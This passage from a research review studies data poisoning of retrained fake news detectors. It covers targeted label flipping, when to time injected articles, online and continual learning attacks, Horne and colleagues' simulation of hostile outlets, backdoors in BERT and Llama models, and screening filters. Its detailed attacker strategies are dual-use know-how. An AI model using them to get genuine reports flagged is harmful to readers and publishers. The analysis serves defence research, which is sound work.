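The worst-hit cluster held about 130 reviews. Planting twice as many, roughly 260 or 2% of the training data, raised the fully retrained model's error rate on that cluster by 50.6 percentage points. Even in the largest attacks, the error rate on reviews outside the targeted cluster rose by less than one percentage point.

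These figures weaken the argument about local majorities. If BERT judged each cluster only from the reviews in it, an equal number of flipped reviews should have brought the cluster's error rate near 50%, and a two-to-one majority should have reversed nearly every verdict. But a two-to-one majority raised the error rate by only 30 points on average in the five worst-hit clusters, and no cluster lost all its correct verdicts. BERT evidently still used what it had learned from other reviews, such as that "dreadful" is rarely praise. A news detector that has learned to recognize the style of fake news well may be protected in the same way, and more than seven copies would then be needed to outvote six reports.

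The planted reviews, however, were only similar to the test reviews. Target Label Flipping uses copies of the target itself, which share all of its features, so it should be more effective per article, though the IMDB experiment doesn't show by how much.

The fully retrained BERT was more accurate on clean reviews than the model in the other column (91.3% against 88.9%), but its verdicts on a single subpopulation were also much easier to change. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries that are more specific to each subpopulation. The quadratic model that Siciliano and colleagues tested on artificial data had the same weakness, because its boundary could shift near the target without changing elsewhere. Operators who fine-tune whole language models as news detectors may gain accuracy but become more exposed to this attack.

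An attacker with several targets also benefits when the targets resemble each other. In an image experiment, Jagielski and colleagues ran an existing attack, Witches' Brew, against sets of 30 pictures. It changed the classification of 13.4% of the pictures when they came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were random members of one class. Likewise, an attacker may find it easier to get several reports on one event flagged than the same number of unrelated articles.

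### Still no test on news

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of either attack on real news articles or on a neural fake news detector. Horne and colleagues had already simulated hostile outlets in a stream of real political news, but they didn't try these two attacks.

The nearest extension comes from four of the same researchers. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real text, with a targeted attack on classifiers that moderate comments. The attacker wants particular misogynistic comments to escape detection and doesn't use trigger phrases. In the reservoir example, the attacker instead wants accurate content to be flagged.

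An earlier two-page chapter that did concern news, *Vulnerabilities Assessment of Deep Learning-Based Fake News Checker Under Poisoning Attacks* (Campanile, Cantiello and colleagues, 2021), proposed to poison the word embeddings that a neural detector uses as input and to compare how well three embedding models resist the attack. This would corrupt the features x but not the labels. The chapter's abstract reports no results.

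Recent research has moved towards other parts of the system. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to June 2026 and lists poisoning attacks that include hidden triggers in the sharing patterns rumour detectors learn from, and false documents in the collections fact-checking systems search. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues) presents an attack that plants such documents to mislead fact-checking agents. It too can change the verdict on a claim the attacker hasn't edited, but it does so through the planted evidence rather than through retraining.

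## How the timing of injected articles affects the damage

The order of the articles makes no difference to a full refit of a logistic regression, but it does matter in strict online learning.

The toy detector gives the article with two quotations a score of p = 0.23. Suppose eleven copies of that article then arrive one at a time, ten labelled "genuine" and one labelled "fake", with η = 0.1. The ten correct copies alone would lower p to 0.12. With the mislabelled copy included, p ends at 0.13 if that copy comes first and at 0.17 if it comes last. A full refit on the eleven copies gives 0.09 in either order.

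### Attacking the last model or every model

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treat the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem. The learner is a linear classifier that takes one step per example:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × (gradient of the loss on example t + λw(t))

The term λw(t) comes from a penalty on large weights and pulls them towards zero at each step. The attacker can change up to K of the T examples in the stream, but must keep every feature within a fixed range. They know the whole stream and its order in advance, as well as the learning algorithm and any defences.

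Let f(w) be the damage that a model with weights w does. A semi-online attacker maximises only the final model's damage, f(w(T)), while a fully online attacker maximises the total damage over all the models along the way, f(w(1)) + … + f(w(T)).

A detector gives verdicts while it learns, so an attacker who wants to discredit it in general is a fully online attacker. An attacker who wants the reservoir report flagged falls between the two, because they care only about the models in use while people are reading the report.

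### How an early example reaches the final model

A change to example i alters the next weights directly, and every later update then passes that alteration on. By the chain rule, its effect on the final weights is a product:

∂w(T)/∂xᵢ = J(T−1) · J(T−2) · … · J(i+1) · ∂w(i+1)/∂xᵢ

For logistic regression, each factor J(s) is (1 − λη)I − ηp(1 − p)xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and η, x and p belong to step s. The penalty shrinks the earlier change in every direction. The example at step s also shrinks it along that example's features, most strongly when p is near 0.5. If an article shares no features with the planted one, only the penalty shrinks the change, so a planted article with rare words keeps its effect longer.

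The learning rate therefore determines both how much an example initially changes the weights and how quickly later examples reduce that change. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three learning rate schedules on streams of 400 examples. The table uses their rates for images. It shows how much equally strong examples would affect the final weights, relative to the last example, if each later update removed a fraction η of an earlier example's effect.

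| Learning rate at step t | Example 1 | Example 200 | Example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Slow decay: 0.1/√t | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Fast decay: 0.25/t | 97 | 1.7 | 1 |

With a constant learning rate, all examples start with the same effect, and the earliest have the most time to fade. With fast decay, the first step is 400 times as large as the last, and the later steps are too small to undo it. With slow decay, the end of the stream is the better place to attack only if later examples also counteract earlier ones, because the penalty in these tests (λ = 0.4) removes only 0.4η of an example's effect per step. If nothing else reduced the effect, the first example would count about four times as much as the last.

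### What the attacks on short streams did

The experiments used artificial data points, two sets of small images, and Spambase, a collection of emails described by numerical features. The learner started from a model trained on separate clean data, and without an attack, its accuracy was above 90% in every case. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error rate.

Wang and Chaudhuri designed three attacks for data streams. One repeatedly alters the example with the largest gradient, and another searches for the best K consecutive examples to alter. The third, Teach-and-Reinforce, alters a batch at the start and spreads the remaining changes evenly over the rest of the stream. They compared these with an older attack that ignores order and with simple label flipping at the start, the end or random positions.

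The best stream attack did more damage than either alternative, except on the artificial points. When targeting the final model, the first two attacks concentrated their changes at the end of the stream for constant and slowly falling rates, and at the start for fast-falling ones, as the table suggests they should. The learner was most vulnerable overall when the rate fell fast. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a model is easier to attack when it depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest using an average of recent models instead, but they didn't test this.

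Fully online attackers chose earlier positions, even when the learning rate was constant. A change affects only the models that come after it, so an early change affects nearly all of them. Teach-and-Reinforce did best in the fully online setting because its later changes renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Damaging every model was harder than damaging only the last one.

The attackers had a lot of power in these tests. The counts of attacked positions for the unbroken runs come from streams in which 10% to 40% of the examples had been changed. The stream attacks also altered features but not labels, whereas someone who publishes articles can't rewrite those of other outlets. The results don't show that label flipping is weak against a single target, because the tests flipped examples from the stream itself and measured overall error, and so included nothing like Target Label Flipping.

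### Attackers who don't know what comes next

No one knows next week's news in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop the assumption that the attacker does. They describe the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a road that comes into view gradually. At each step the attacker sees the current weights w(t) and the incoming example, and decides what to replace that example with. The aim is to minimise

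Σ γᵗ × [c × (distance of w(t) from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to example t)]

The constant c balances the attack's success against the penalty for tampering. The discount γ, which was 0.99 in the tests, makes later steps count for less.

In one version of the attack, the attacker uses past examples to predict future ones, plans a series of changes, makes only the first and then plans again. This is called model predictive control. A second version uses reinforcement learning to train a fixed attack policy beforehand.

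In one test, the target was a program that tracks the centres of two clusters of points, and the attacker tried to push the centres away from the data. Attacks were scored over 500 steps, with lower scores better for the attacker. The score was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker who considered only the current step, and 1,265 for an attacker who planned ahead. This was close to the 1,256 scored by an attacker who knew all the future data. On ten real datasets, the planning attacker matched the all-knowing one in the seven cases where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse when it could look only 20 steps ahead.

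The successful attacks made large changes early to move the model quickly, then small ones to hold it in place. The greedy attacker skipped the large early changes and barely moved the model. The successful attacks favored early action partly because of discounting, which gives step 300 only about 5% of the weight of the first step.

Not knowing the future data therefore hindered the attacker very little. But the data in these tests came from a distribution that never changed, and the attacker had 1,000 earlier examples to study. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by guessing the distribution wrongly. With γ = 0.99, that limit is useful only if the guess is off by less than about 0.01, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. Planning would be harder if the news changed over time, though an attacker who is about to publish a batch of articles knows at least that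 part of the future data.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study the most damage an attacker could do by watching the learner and adapting. They assume each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and they measure the average damage over an endless run. Under these conditions, the best attack depends on the learner's current weights, and being early or late in the run makes no difference by itself.

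Bose and colleagues computed upper limits on the damage to linear classifiers with 1% to 5% poison. The tasks included telling pairs of images apart and scoring chatbot answers for helpfulness. Every attack they tried did less damage than the limit. The limits varied with the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and a poor choice of either left the learner much more exposed. They leave neural networks to future work.

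### When clean examples can keep up

How long poison lasts also depends on how quickly clean examples repair the damage. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) prove this with two extreme cases in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. In both, the weights start at zero, η is 1, no feature vector can be longer than 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

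In the easy-to-learn case, each example is a single number, +1 or −1, and its sign is its label. The model has one weight and is right whenever that weight is positive. If the weight is zero or above, a poisoned example can push it no lower than −0.5, and the next clean example always brings it back above zero. Each poisoned example causes at most one error, so the attacker can't make the model misclassify more than 10% of the clean examples, apart from a possible extra error on the first one.

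In the hard case there are 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them, so it teaches the model only about that feature. The attacker's example involves 1,000 features and pushes each of their weights slightly in the wrong direction. This lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while the ten clean examples in between raise it by at most 5.2.

The attacker pushes down only weights that are zero or positive, so no weight falls much below zero and the sum can't keep dropping. The proof uses this to show that, most of the time, fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 weights are zero or positive. With probability above 99%, the model misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples.

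News detectors can resemble either case. Nearly every article affects the weight of a feature such as the number of quotations, so clean articles correct that weight constantly. In a detector that counts words, the weights for rare words get few corrections, and one long injected article can affect hundreds of them. But a clean article also contains many words, so it corrects more weights at once than a clean example in the proof does.

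Wang and colleagues also ran tests on tumour records, two sets of images and IMDB film reviews, which were the only text data. Poisoned examples were placed at random and made up 10% of each stream. The error rate on clean examples was highest for the film reviews with all three data filters, and with weak filters the attack caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. The tumour records had the lowest error rate.

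Film reviews had the highest error rates even though they had only 100 features and the images had 784, so the number of features alone doesn't explain this ranking. Wang and colleagues point out that the images are more regular, since all are centred and similar in size. The error rates also include mistakes that the learner would have made without an attack, which are more common on hard tasks, so the ranking doesn't separate the damage done by poison from the difficulty of the task.

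### Networks that train on one batch after another

Neural detectors rarely learn from one article at a time. A more realistic design keeps training the same network on each new batch, which researchers call continual learning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes such models as more resistant to traditional poisoning because they change over time. It lists slow poisoning over many updates as an open problem, and later experiments cast doubt on the resistance it describes.

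Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained a network on ten kinds of image, two kinds at a time. In the third pair, they blurred every training image of one kind and left the labels correct. The network used a method that, like the distillation in C2EFND, is meant to preserve the old model's outputs.

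At the end of training, accuracy on the first two pairs was 43.8%, compared with 62.3% without the attack. On the last two pairs, which the attacker hadn't altered, it was 50.2% instead of 63.9%. When the network trained on all five pairs together, the same blurred images changed accuracy on the other pairs by less than half a percentage point. With EWC, another method against forgetting, the attack lowered accuracy on earlier pairs but not on later ones.

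The attack worked well only when the attacker altered nearly all the images of the chosen kind. In another test with more kinds of image, altering 80% of the chosen kind had much less effect than altering all of it. Someone attacking a fake news detector would rarely control so much of a weekly batch, but might if the operator updates the detector on a small set of articles about one new event.

Storing 2,000 old images kept the damage from spreading to other pairs. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic because their attacker could poison only one pair, so the stored images from earlier pairs were certain to be clean.

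*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies how often an attacker strikes. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of all batches and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method in the family it analyses can guarantee that the model approaches the right answer. The learner can't tell such an attack from a real change in the data. This is a serious problem for fake news detectors, which retrain to keep up with real changes in the news.

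Occasional attacks are easier to defend against. If the attacker poisons only K of T batches, a method that checks successive updates against each other can keep the extra error within a limit proportional to K²/T, so doubling the number of batches while K stays the same halves the limit. The proof covers linear regression with poisoned labels. Hu and Duan also poisoned 10 of 100 batches in experiments on images. A learner that mixed clean stored images into each batch did better than EWC, and on one of the two datasets the accuracy curve showed little sign of the attack.

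For language models, late poison usually has more effect than early poison. Souly and colleagues found in a backdoor experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that poisoned examples at the beginning of the training data mostly had no effect, while those at the end worked well if there were at least about 100. The attack was most successful when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. Further training on clean data then reduced its success to almost nothing.

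These results seem to conflict with those of Pawlak and colleagues, who found that poisoning the first batch did the most harm to later training. The difference may come from what each model had learned before the attack. Llama had already learned language, so clean examples could gradually undo the one behavior the attack had added. The image network was still learning its basic features from the first batch, and its later training built on them.

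The learning rate also affects how much the order of training data matters. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports tests without poison in which the Qwen3-4B language model trained on the same two blocks of examples in either order. For one pair of blocks, switching the order changed the score by 9.55 percentage points with a falling learning rate and by 15.12 with a constant one. As in the linear models, a constant rate gives the last block larger updates than a falling rate does.

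### When the operator shuffles the store and starts again

Most of these findings about position don't apply if the operator retrains the detector from scratch on all the stored articles in shuffled order. A neural network's result may still vary a little with the order, but the attacker can't choose the order because the shuffle sets it. Whether a planted article entered the store first or last makes no difference, and a falling learning rate no longer favours early articles.

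Shuffling isn't a defence, though, because it spreads the planted articles evenly through training, which was the most effective arrangement for the attacker in the tests by Souly and colleagues.

The contrast between easy and hard learning also remains. In the one-feature case, a refit with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones gives the correct label a probability of 10/11, so the model makes no errors. In the case with 10,000 features, suppose the attacker divides 100,000 poisoned examples evenly among ten blocks of 1,000 features. Then 100 clean examples and 10,000 weak poisoned ones pull on each weight. These pulls balance at a weight of about −0.05, just on the wrong side of zero. The model therefore misclassifies every clean example, even though it keeps all the clean data, because each clean example provides too little information.

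Hu and Duan's argument about drift probably applies in part to detectors that also retrain on old articles. Their proof concerns models that don't keep old data, but keeping all the old articles doesn't show which recent ones reflect a real change and which ones an attacker planted.

Timing still matters because of the retraining date and the memory window. If the operator retrains every Sunday on the last eight weeks of news, an article published on Monday has no effect for six days, while one published on Saturday can affect verdicts the next day. Both articles are included in the same eight retrainings. The attacker therefore loses nothing by publishing late, provided the label arrives before the Sunday update.

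The semi-online attacker corresponds to someone who needs the wrong verdict after one particular retraining, and whose articles can enter at any time in the preceding eight weeks. An attacker who wants many weeks of wrong verdicts does better to publish everything between two updates. In the earlier example, 400 articles spread over four weeks kept an eight-week store at its peak poison share for five retrainings, whereas publishing all 400 in one week would keep it there for eight.

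An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can still publish early and wait, because an article keeps its full effect until it leaves the training window.

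## Poisoning simulated on forty weeks of political news

In 2019, Horne and colleagues simulated attacks by hostile outlets on a stream of real articles. They used their 2018 collection, with 16 outlets in each class, and started every attack on 1 April. They retrained their main detector, a random forest, every week on the last eight weeks of articles, giving each article its outlet's label.

The simulation included three attacks. In evasion, outlets padded their articles with mainstream text. In poisoning, they published mainstream-style news for a while. In blocking, they stopped the detector's operator from collecting their articles.

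### Padding false articles with real news

For the evasion attack, Horne and colleagues paired each article from an attacking outlet with a random mainstream article from the same week and copied sentences from the mainstream article into the attacker's. The number of added sentences ranged from 10% to 150% of the original length. At 150%, a ten-sentence article gains fifteen mainstream sentences, which make up 60% of the final text. The smaller amounts represent open copying, and the largest represent the hidden text described earlier.

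The static forest's performance fell as more outlets joined in and copied more, and it did not recover. The retrained forest's performance also fell at first but returned to its original level within weeks, even when the outlets copied a lot. Horne and colleagues conclude that the forest relies less on features that unreliable articles lack than on features they have, such as highly emotional writing, which remains when sober sentences are added.

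The recovery depended on labels taken from the outlets' ratings, which didn't change. The padded articles therefore entered the store as "fake" and gave the forest correctly labelled examples of the new attack. A detector that labels its own training data would not have had this help.

Language models have since made evasion harder to undo. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) studied cheap, mass-produced articles that imitate local news. A detector based on BERT separated them from real local news with an F1 of 89%. Its F1 fell to 48–50% after GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote the imitations.

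Shahriar and colleagues then continued training the detector on correctly labelled rewrites. F1 rose by 20 to 22 percentage points with half of the available rewrites and reached 74–75% with all of them. Performance on the original articles fell by 3%, or by 1% when the training data also included some of the old imitations. Retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss, whereas the random forest of 2018 recovered fully. This may be because rewrites replace the telltale sentences that padding leaves in place. The very low learning rate, a hundredth of the original, may also have limited the recovery. Pink slime isn't the same as fake news, however. For 60% of these articles, none of three fake news detectors classified the article as fake.

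*RADAR* (2026) reports a similar benefit for fake news itself. Its detector looks up related texts and trains over several rounds against a language model that rewrites news with altered facts. The detector generally improved from round to round, and there was some evidence that it also got better at spotting fakes from a generator it hadn't trained against. Here too, the labels are reliable because the researchers know which articles their generator altered.

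### Real news from outlets with a bad rating

In the simulated poisoning attack, one or five unreliable outlets published mainstream-style articles, still labeled "fake", for one, two, four or eight weeks. Horne and colleagues replaced the features of the outlets' articles with those of random mainstream articles from the same week. They then deleted those mainstream articles from the mainstream class to simulate outlets that had started to write properly rather than copying mainstream articles. They ran the same test with biased outlets.

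The simulated attacker wanted the detector to flag mainstream articles, which would discredit both the mainstream outlets and the detector. ROC AUC fell sharply when the attack began, stayed low while it lasted and recovered almost at once when it stopped. But in the eight-week attacks, nearly all the additional errors were false negatives, in which the forest classified the attackers' articles as mainstream. It flagged few genuine mainstream articles, mostly towards the end of the attack by unreliable outlets.

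Horne and colleagues summed this up in the heading "Poison attacks harm the attacker more than the victim." The outlet has to understand how the detector learns and stop publishing its usual stories for weeks, but the attack gets few mainstream articles flagged.

### What the fall in performance measured

Poisoned training data probably caused little of the fall in ROC AUC. The injected articles were also used as test items, with "unreliable" as their correct label. Each one that a forest classified as mainstream therefore counted as a false negative, even though its style was mainstream.

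A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all outlets publish equally often and ROC AUC is 0.94 before the attack. The injected articles are random draws from mainstream news, so on average no detector can rank them above other mainstream articles. Their ROC AUC is 0.5. The combined figure is then

one attacking outlet: (15/16) × 0.94 + (1/16) × 0.5 = 0.91

five attacking outlets: (11/16) × 0.94 + (5/16) × 0.5 = 0.80

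A forest that had never trained on a poisoned article would show the same fall. This also explains why ROC AUC falls as soon as the attack begins, when the store holds hardly any poison, and recovers as soon as the attack ends, although the store is then at its most poisoned. After an eight-week attack, every week in the forest's memory is from the attack.

The period just after the attack is therefore more informative than the attack itself. With five attackers of average size, about 19% of the store was mainstream-style articles labelled "fake", but the forest still ranked ordinary articles about as well as before. This is good evidence that such a forest can tolerate many randomly chosen false labels.

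The small number of false positives also follows largely from the size of the attack. Because the injected articles were a random sample, they were spread across the whole range of mainstream writing. If y outlets of equal size attack for k weeks, up to the eight that the memory holds, then

share of mainstream-style articles labelled "fake" = (k/8) × (y/16)

This share is 31% for five outlets and eight weeks, and 6% for one outlet. A forest that can't distinguish the mislabelled articles from the others would give a typical mainstream article a p of about 0.31, well below 0.5. It would take at least nine of the sixteen unreliable outlets to push the typical article over the threshold. At 31%, some articles will happen to have mostly mislabelled neighbours, which may explain the few false positives near the end.

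Horne and colleagues suggest that the attack might work better if it lasted much longer than the detector's memory. By this calculation, a longer attack would prolong the effect but not strengthen it, because the attack's share of the training data stops rising once it has filled the detector's eight-week memory.

### Aiming at one article

An attacker who wants a single report flagged can concentrate the false labels in one part of the training data, without having to change how the detector classifies typical mainstream news. Random forests appear to be especially vulnerable to this.

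Each tree in a standard random forest trains on articles drawn at random from the store with replacement, so about 63% of the trees train on any given article. Suppose the store contains one copy of the reservoir report, labelled "fake", and no correctly labelled version. If the trees grow until they fit their training data exactly, every tree that drew the copy will classify the original as fake, and those trees form a majority. If the store also contains the newspaper's own report, labelled "genuine", the attacker needs at least two copies. Trees that stop growing earlier would be harder to poison.

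Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this kind of attack on 30 tables of numbers. Each test replaced one to five training rows, at most 1.2% of the training data, with exact copies of a target row carrying the wrong label. This almost always flipped the random forest's prediction for the target but hardly ever flipped a logistic regression's.

The study dealt mainly with two models that read the labelled rows when making a prediction instead of training on them. Adding one falsely labelled copy of a target flipped 53% of the correct predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three copies flipped almost all. Copies with the true label flipped almost none, which shows that the false label caused the flips, not the duplication. Performance on other rows hardly changed. Most of the targets that were still classified correctly after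 even five false copies already had a correctly labelled duplicate in the data.

None of the data sets contained news, and they were much smaller than an eight-week store of about 21,000 articles. But Horne and colleagues' detector is also a random forest that works on a table of numbers, so it may resist random poisoning well and still be vulnerable to a handful of copies.

The 2019 simulation couldn't have revealed this. Horne and colleagues deleted the mainstream originals of the injected articles and tested the forest only on each new week of articles, not on older ones whose verdicts might have changed after retraining. ROC AUC wouldn't have revealed it either, since one changed verdict barely affects the score.

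Song, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, show that high average accuracy can hide a detector's failure on particular claims. They grouped short posts about Covid-19 by the claims they made, chose one group at a time and trained a BERT detector to misjudge posts that made those claims. The detector's accuracy on other posts fell only from 97.0% to 96.3%, but it misjudged 88.5% of the targeted ones. It flagged all 30 genuine test posts in the largest group as fake, although nobody had altered their text.

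Song and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more power than a hostile publisher. This attacker trains the whole model, repeating the mislabelled posts ten times and removing the correctly labelled posts on the same claim. The attacker then offers the model for download. The experiment shows that targeted damage can go unnoticed, but it does not show that a publisher could cause such damage.

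*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* argues that even an average success rate over many random targets can mislead, because it mixes easy targets with hard ones. It proposes sorting targets by how consistently the model classifies them correctly during clean training, which doesn't require running any attack. A new version of the news simulation could report results separately for each group.

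The claim that poisoning hurts the attacker most is plausible for an outlet that wants to discredit mainstream news in general, but the simulation gives little reason to extend it to an attacker with a single target. A poorly rated outlet can publish a few copies of one report without giving up its usual stories. Horne and colleagues themselves mention that Infowars had copied articles from the Associated Press. Such copies enter the training data as "fake" even if the outlet only wanted to look respectable.

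### Outlets that withhold their articles

An attacking outlet can block the operator's software from collecting its articles and still publish as usual. Readers continue to share the articles, and the detector still has to classify them. Horne and colleagues simulated this by removing one, five or ten outlets from the training data but not from the test data. Blocking works through retraining, as poisoning does, but it isn't poisoning in the strict sense because nothing false enters the store.

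For eight weeks the forest performed as before, because its training data still included the outlets' earlier articles. Once these had dropped out, in late May, performance fell sharply, and it fell further when more outlets took part. Even one outlet caused a large drop, although that test used the most prolific outlet of each type (True Pundit for unreliable outlets and News Busters for biased ones). Horne and colleagues consider blocking to be the worst of the three attacks.

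The effect of a single outlet is surprising, because the forests had on average performed fairly well on outlets they had never seen. But a prolific outlet makes up a large part of the test set, and the forest had probably learned to recognise True Pundit's style as well as unreliable writing in general.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the poisoning test. When five outlets publish mainstream-style news for eight weeks, the store also has none of their ordinary articles from that period, yet the forest recovered almost at once when those articles returned. The attacking outlets may have been different ones. A week of correctly labelled articles may also be enough for the forest to relearn an outlet, which can't happen if the outlet keeps blocking. If so, this would be strong evidence that retraining repairs damage quickly.

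Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined robots.txt files, in which websites state which automated programs may visit them. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI company's crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, the share among reputable sites was 23%. Some sites also refuse to send pages to these crawlers, and 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites did so for two of Anthropic's crawlers.

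These rules apply to named AI crawlers, and a detector's operator might use another program or get the articles from users' posts. But poisoning would become easier if reputable outlets disappeared from the store. If five unreliable outlets copied mainstream news while all sixteen mainstream outlets remained, the copies would be 5 of every 21 mainstream-style articles, or 24%. If 60% of the mainstream outlets dropped out, the copies would make up 44%. No one appears to have simulated copying and dropout together.

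### Whether retraining protects or exposes a detector

Horne and colleagues recommend retraining as a remedy for both drift and attacks, whereas Siciliano and colleagues treat it as an attacker's way in. In their 2023 paper, Siciliano and colleagues call the area "uncharted territory" and cite the earlier work only for drift and retraining, although that work had already simulated poisoning on real news. Their paper added an attack on a single target that the attacker doesn't edit.

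The two positions are compatible. Retraining shifts a detector's predictions towards the labels in its store, so it repairs damage when new labels are correct and spreads damage when they aren't, while a static detector gets neither effect.

| Attack | Labels entering the store | Static forest | Forest retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with mainstream text | Correct | Stays worse | Recovers within weeks |
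| Random mainstream-style articles from unreliable outlets | Wrong for the text during the attack, correct afterwards | Not simulated, but the trees can't change | Few extra false positives, quick recovery |
| Copies of one genuine article | Wrong, and concentrated on one article | Not simulated, but the trees can't change | Not simulated on news, but random forests usually flipped on other data |
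| Blocking | None from the blocking outlets | Not simulated, but the trees can't change | Large fall after eight weeks |

Retraining helps most clearly against evasion, where the attacker changes the text but not the label. The poisoning simulation looks reassuring partly because Horne and colleagues ended each attack within eight weeks and supplied reliable labels afterward, and an operator can't count on either condition.

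Hu and Duan's theory makes a similar division. A model can recover from occasional attacks, or from frequent attacks that add only limited noise with no consistent direction, but there is no such guarantee when frequent poison keeps pushing it one way. The attacks of Horne and colleagues pushed one way but stopped, so they roughly fit among the recoverable cases.

Hu and Duan also point out that an operator who watches the model for sudden changes can't tell from the size of a change whether it is harmful. A large change in the weights may come from a poisoned batch that damages a sound model, or from a clean batch that corrects a damaged one. An operator who rejects every large change could therefore reject the clean batches that would repair the model.

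Operators who retrain only when the data seem to have changed face a related problem. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject a fake change, which may make the model adapt when it shouldn't or slow its adaptation to a real change.

Other kinds of model may not recover quickly either. Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, varying how densely they packed the poisoned samples and how often the samples appeared. Nearly all these attacks worked almost perfectly at first, but further training on clean data weakened some more than others. An operator therefore can't tell from how well an attack works at first how long the repair will take.

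No one appears to have repeated the 2019 poisoning simulation on newer dated articles with a fake news detector. The closest successor is Wang and Feizi's benchmark, which uses the dated HuffPost headlines and monthly updates described earlier. The attacker can insert and remove any number of training samples, so the benchmark covers both poisoning and blocking, but it limits how early the attack starts or how long it lasts. It assumes that an attacker can choose when to publish a headline but can't backdate it.

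Wang and Feizi also measure damage differently, reporting the share of test headlines for which no attack within the time limit could change a correct prediction. This counts each vulnerable headline as a failure, whereas an average could hide it. But the benchmark task is to predict a headline's category, not whether it is fake, and they calculated what an attack could achieve without running one.

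## Defences and what they cost in adaptivity

An operator who wants the benefits of retraining without the damage from false labels has to limit how much new articles can change the model. These limits also apply to honest reports about new events, so each one slows the detector's response to real news.

### Screening articles as they arrive

In a 2019 study of online learning, Wang and colleagues analysed three filters that screen examples before training. Here x is an article's features, y is its label, and μ_y is the centroid, or average features, of articles with that label. Bars around a list of numbers denote its length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

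norm limit: accept if ‖x‖ ≤ R

distance to centroid: accept if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r

Slab: accept if |(μ_fake − μ_genuine) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ r

The norm limit rejects articles with extreme features, whatever their label. The distance filter rejects articles that are too far, in any direction, from others with the same label. The slab filter measures only differences along the line between the two centroids, so it ignores any feature whose average is the same for fake and genuine articles.

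Suppose the average fake article has four exclamation marks and one quotation, and the average genuine article has one exclamation mark and five quotations. The target article has no exclamation marks and two quotations. A third feature counts uses of a word that has only just appeared in the news, so its average is zero for both labels.

| Incoming article | Label | Norm | Distance | Slab score |
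|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | "fake" (wrong) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 16 |
| Typical fake that uses the new word six times | "fake" (right) | 7.3 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Urgent bulletin with no quotations or exclamation marks | "genuine" (right) | 0 | 5.1 | 17 |

The operator wants to reject the copy and keep both the fake on the new subject and the bulletin. A norm limit strict enough to stop the copy also rejects the fake on the new subject, and a distance filter strict enough to stop it rejects both honest examples. Slab does better with a threshold just under 16, which stops the copy and accepts the fake on the new subject but rejects the bulletin. It would also reject a well-written fake with the same counts as the target, even though the label "fake" would be correct and a detector needs such examples to learn what careful fabrications look like.

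The norm limit also ranks last in theory. In strict online learning, each example moves the weights along its own features. To bring the model to chosen weights w*, the attacker plants examples that point from the current weights towards w*. A norm limit restricts the size of these examples but not their direction. Wang and colleagues prove that about C · ln(λ/ε) examples are enough, where λ is the length of w* and ε is how close the model has to come. Getting ten times closer takes only about 2.3C more examples. Lowering the limit R raises C but also rejects more clean articles. An attacker who has to publish readable text has less freedom than the one in this proof, who can choose any numbers as features.

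The other two filters can block the attack completely if their thresholds are tight enough. If a threshold is loose enough to accept examples with all features near zero, the attacker can again poison the detector quickly, using small examples that point in any direction.

Wang and colleagues tested the filters on the four datasets described earlier. In one test, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream to turn the classifier into its exact opposite. Slab could block these attacks with a threshold that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the stream and aimed to cause errors throughout, Slab again did best on all four datasets. The distance filter beat the norm limit on the tumour records and images but not on the film reviews, the only text dataset. Error rates were mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples.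 Stricter filters removed so many clean examples that the model learned slowly.

Reversing a whole classifier is a much bigger change than flipping one verdict, and Wang and colleagues left attacks on single items to future work. Slab should give some protection when the target is a genuine article that the detector classifies confidently, because copies of it mislabelled as fake lie far from the fake centroid along the line Slab measures. Targets near the decision boundary should get less protection. A mislabelled copy of an article halfway between the centroids scores only half as much as one at the genuine centroid, and many correctly labelled fakes may score the same.

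A filter that misses the planted articles can make the poisoning worse by removing clean ones. In the earlier example, the eight-week store held 400 planted articles and 8,000 clean ones, a poison share of 4.8%. If a filter removed a fifth of the clean articles and none of the planted ones, the share would rise to 5.9%.

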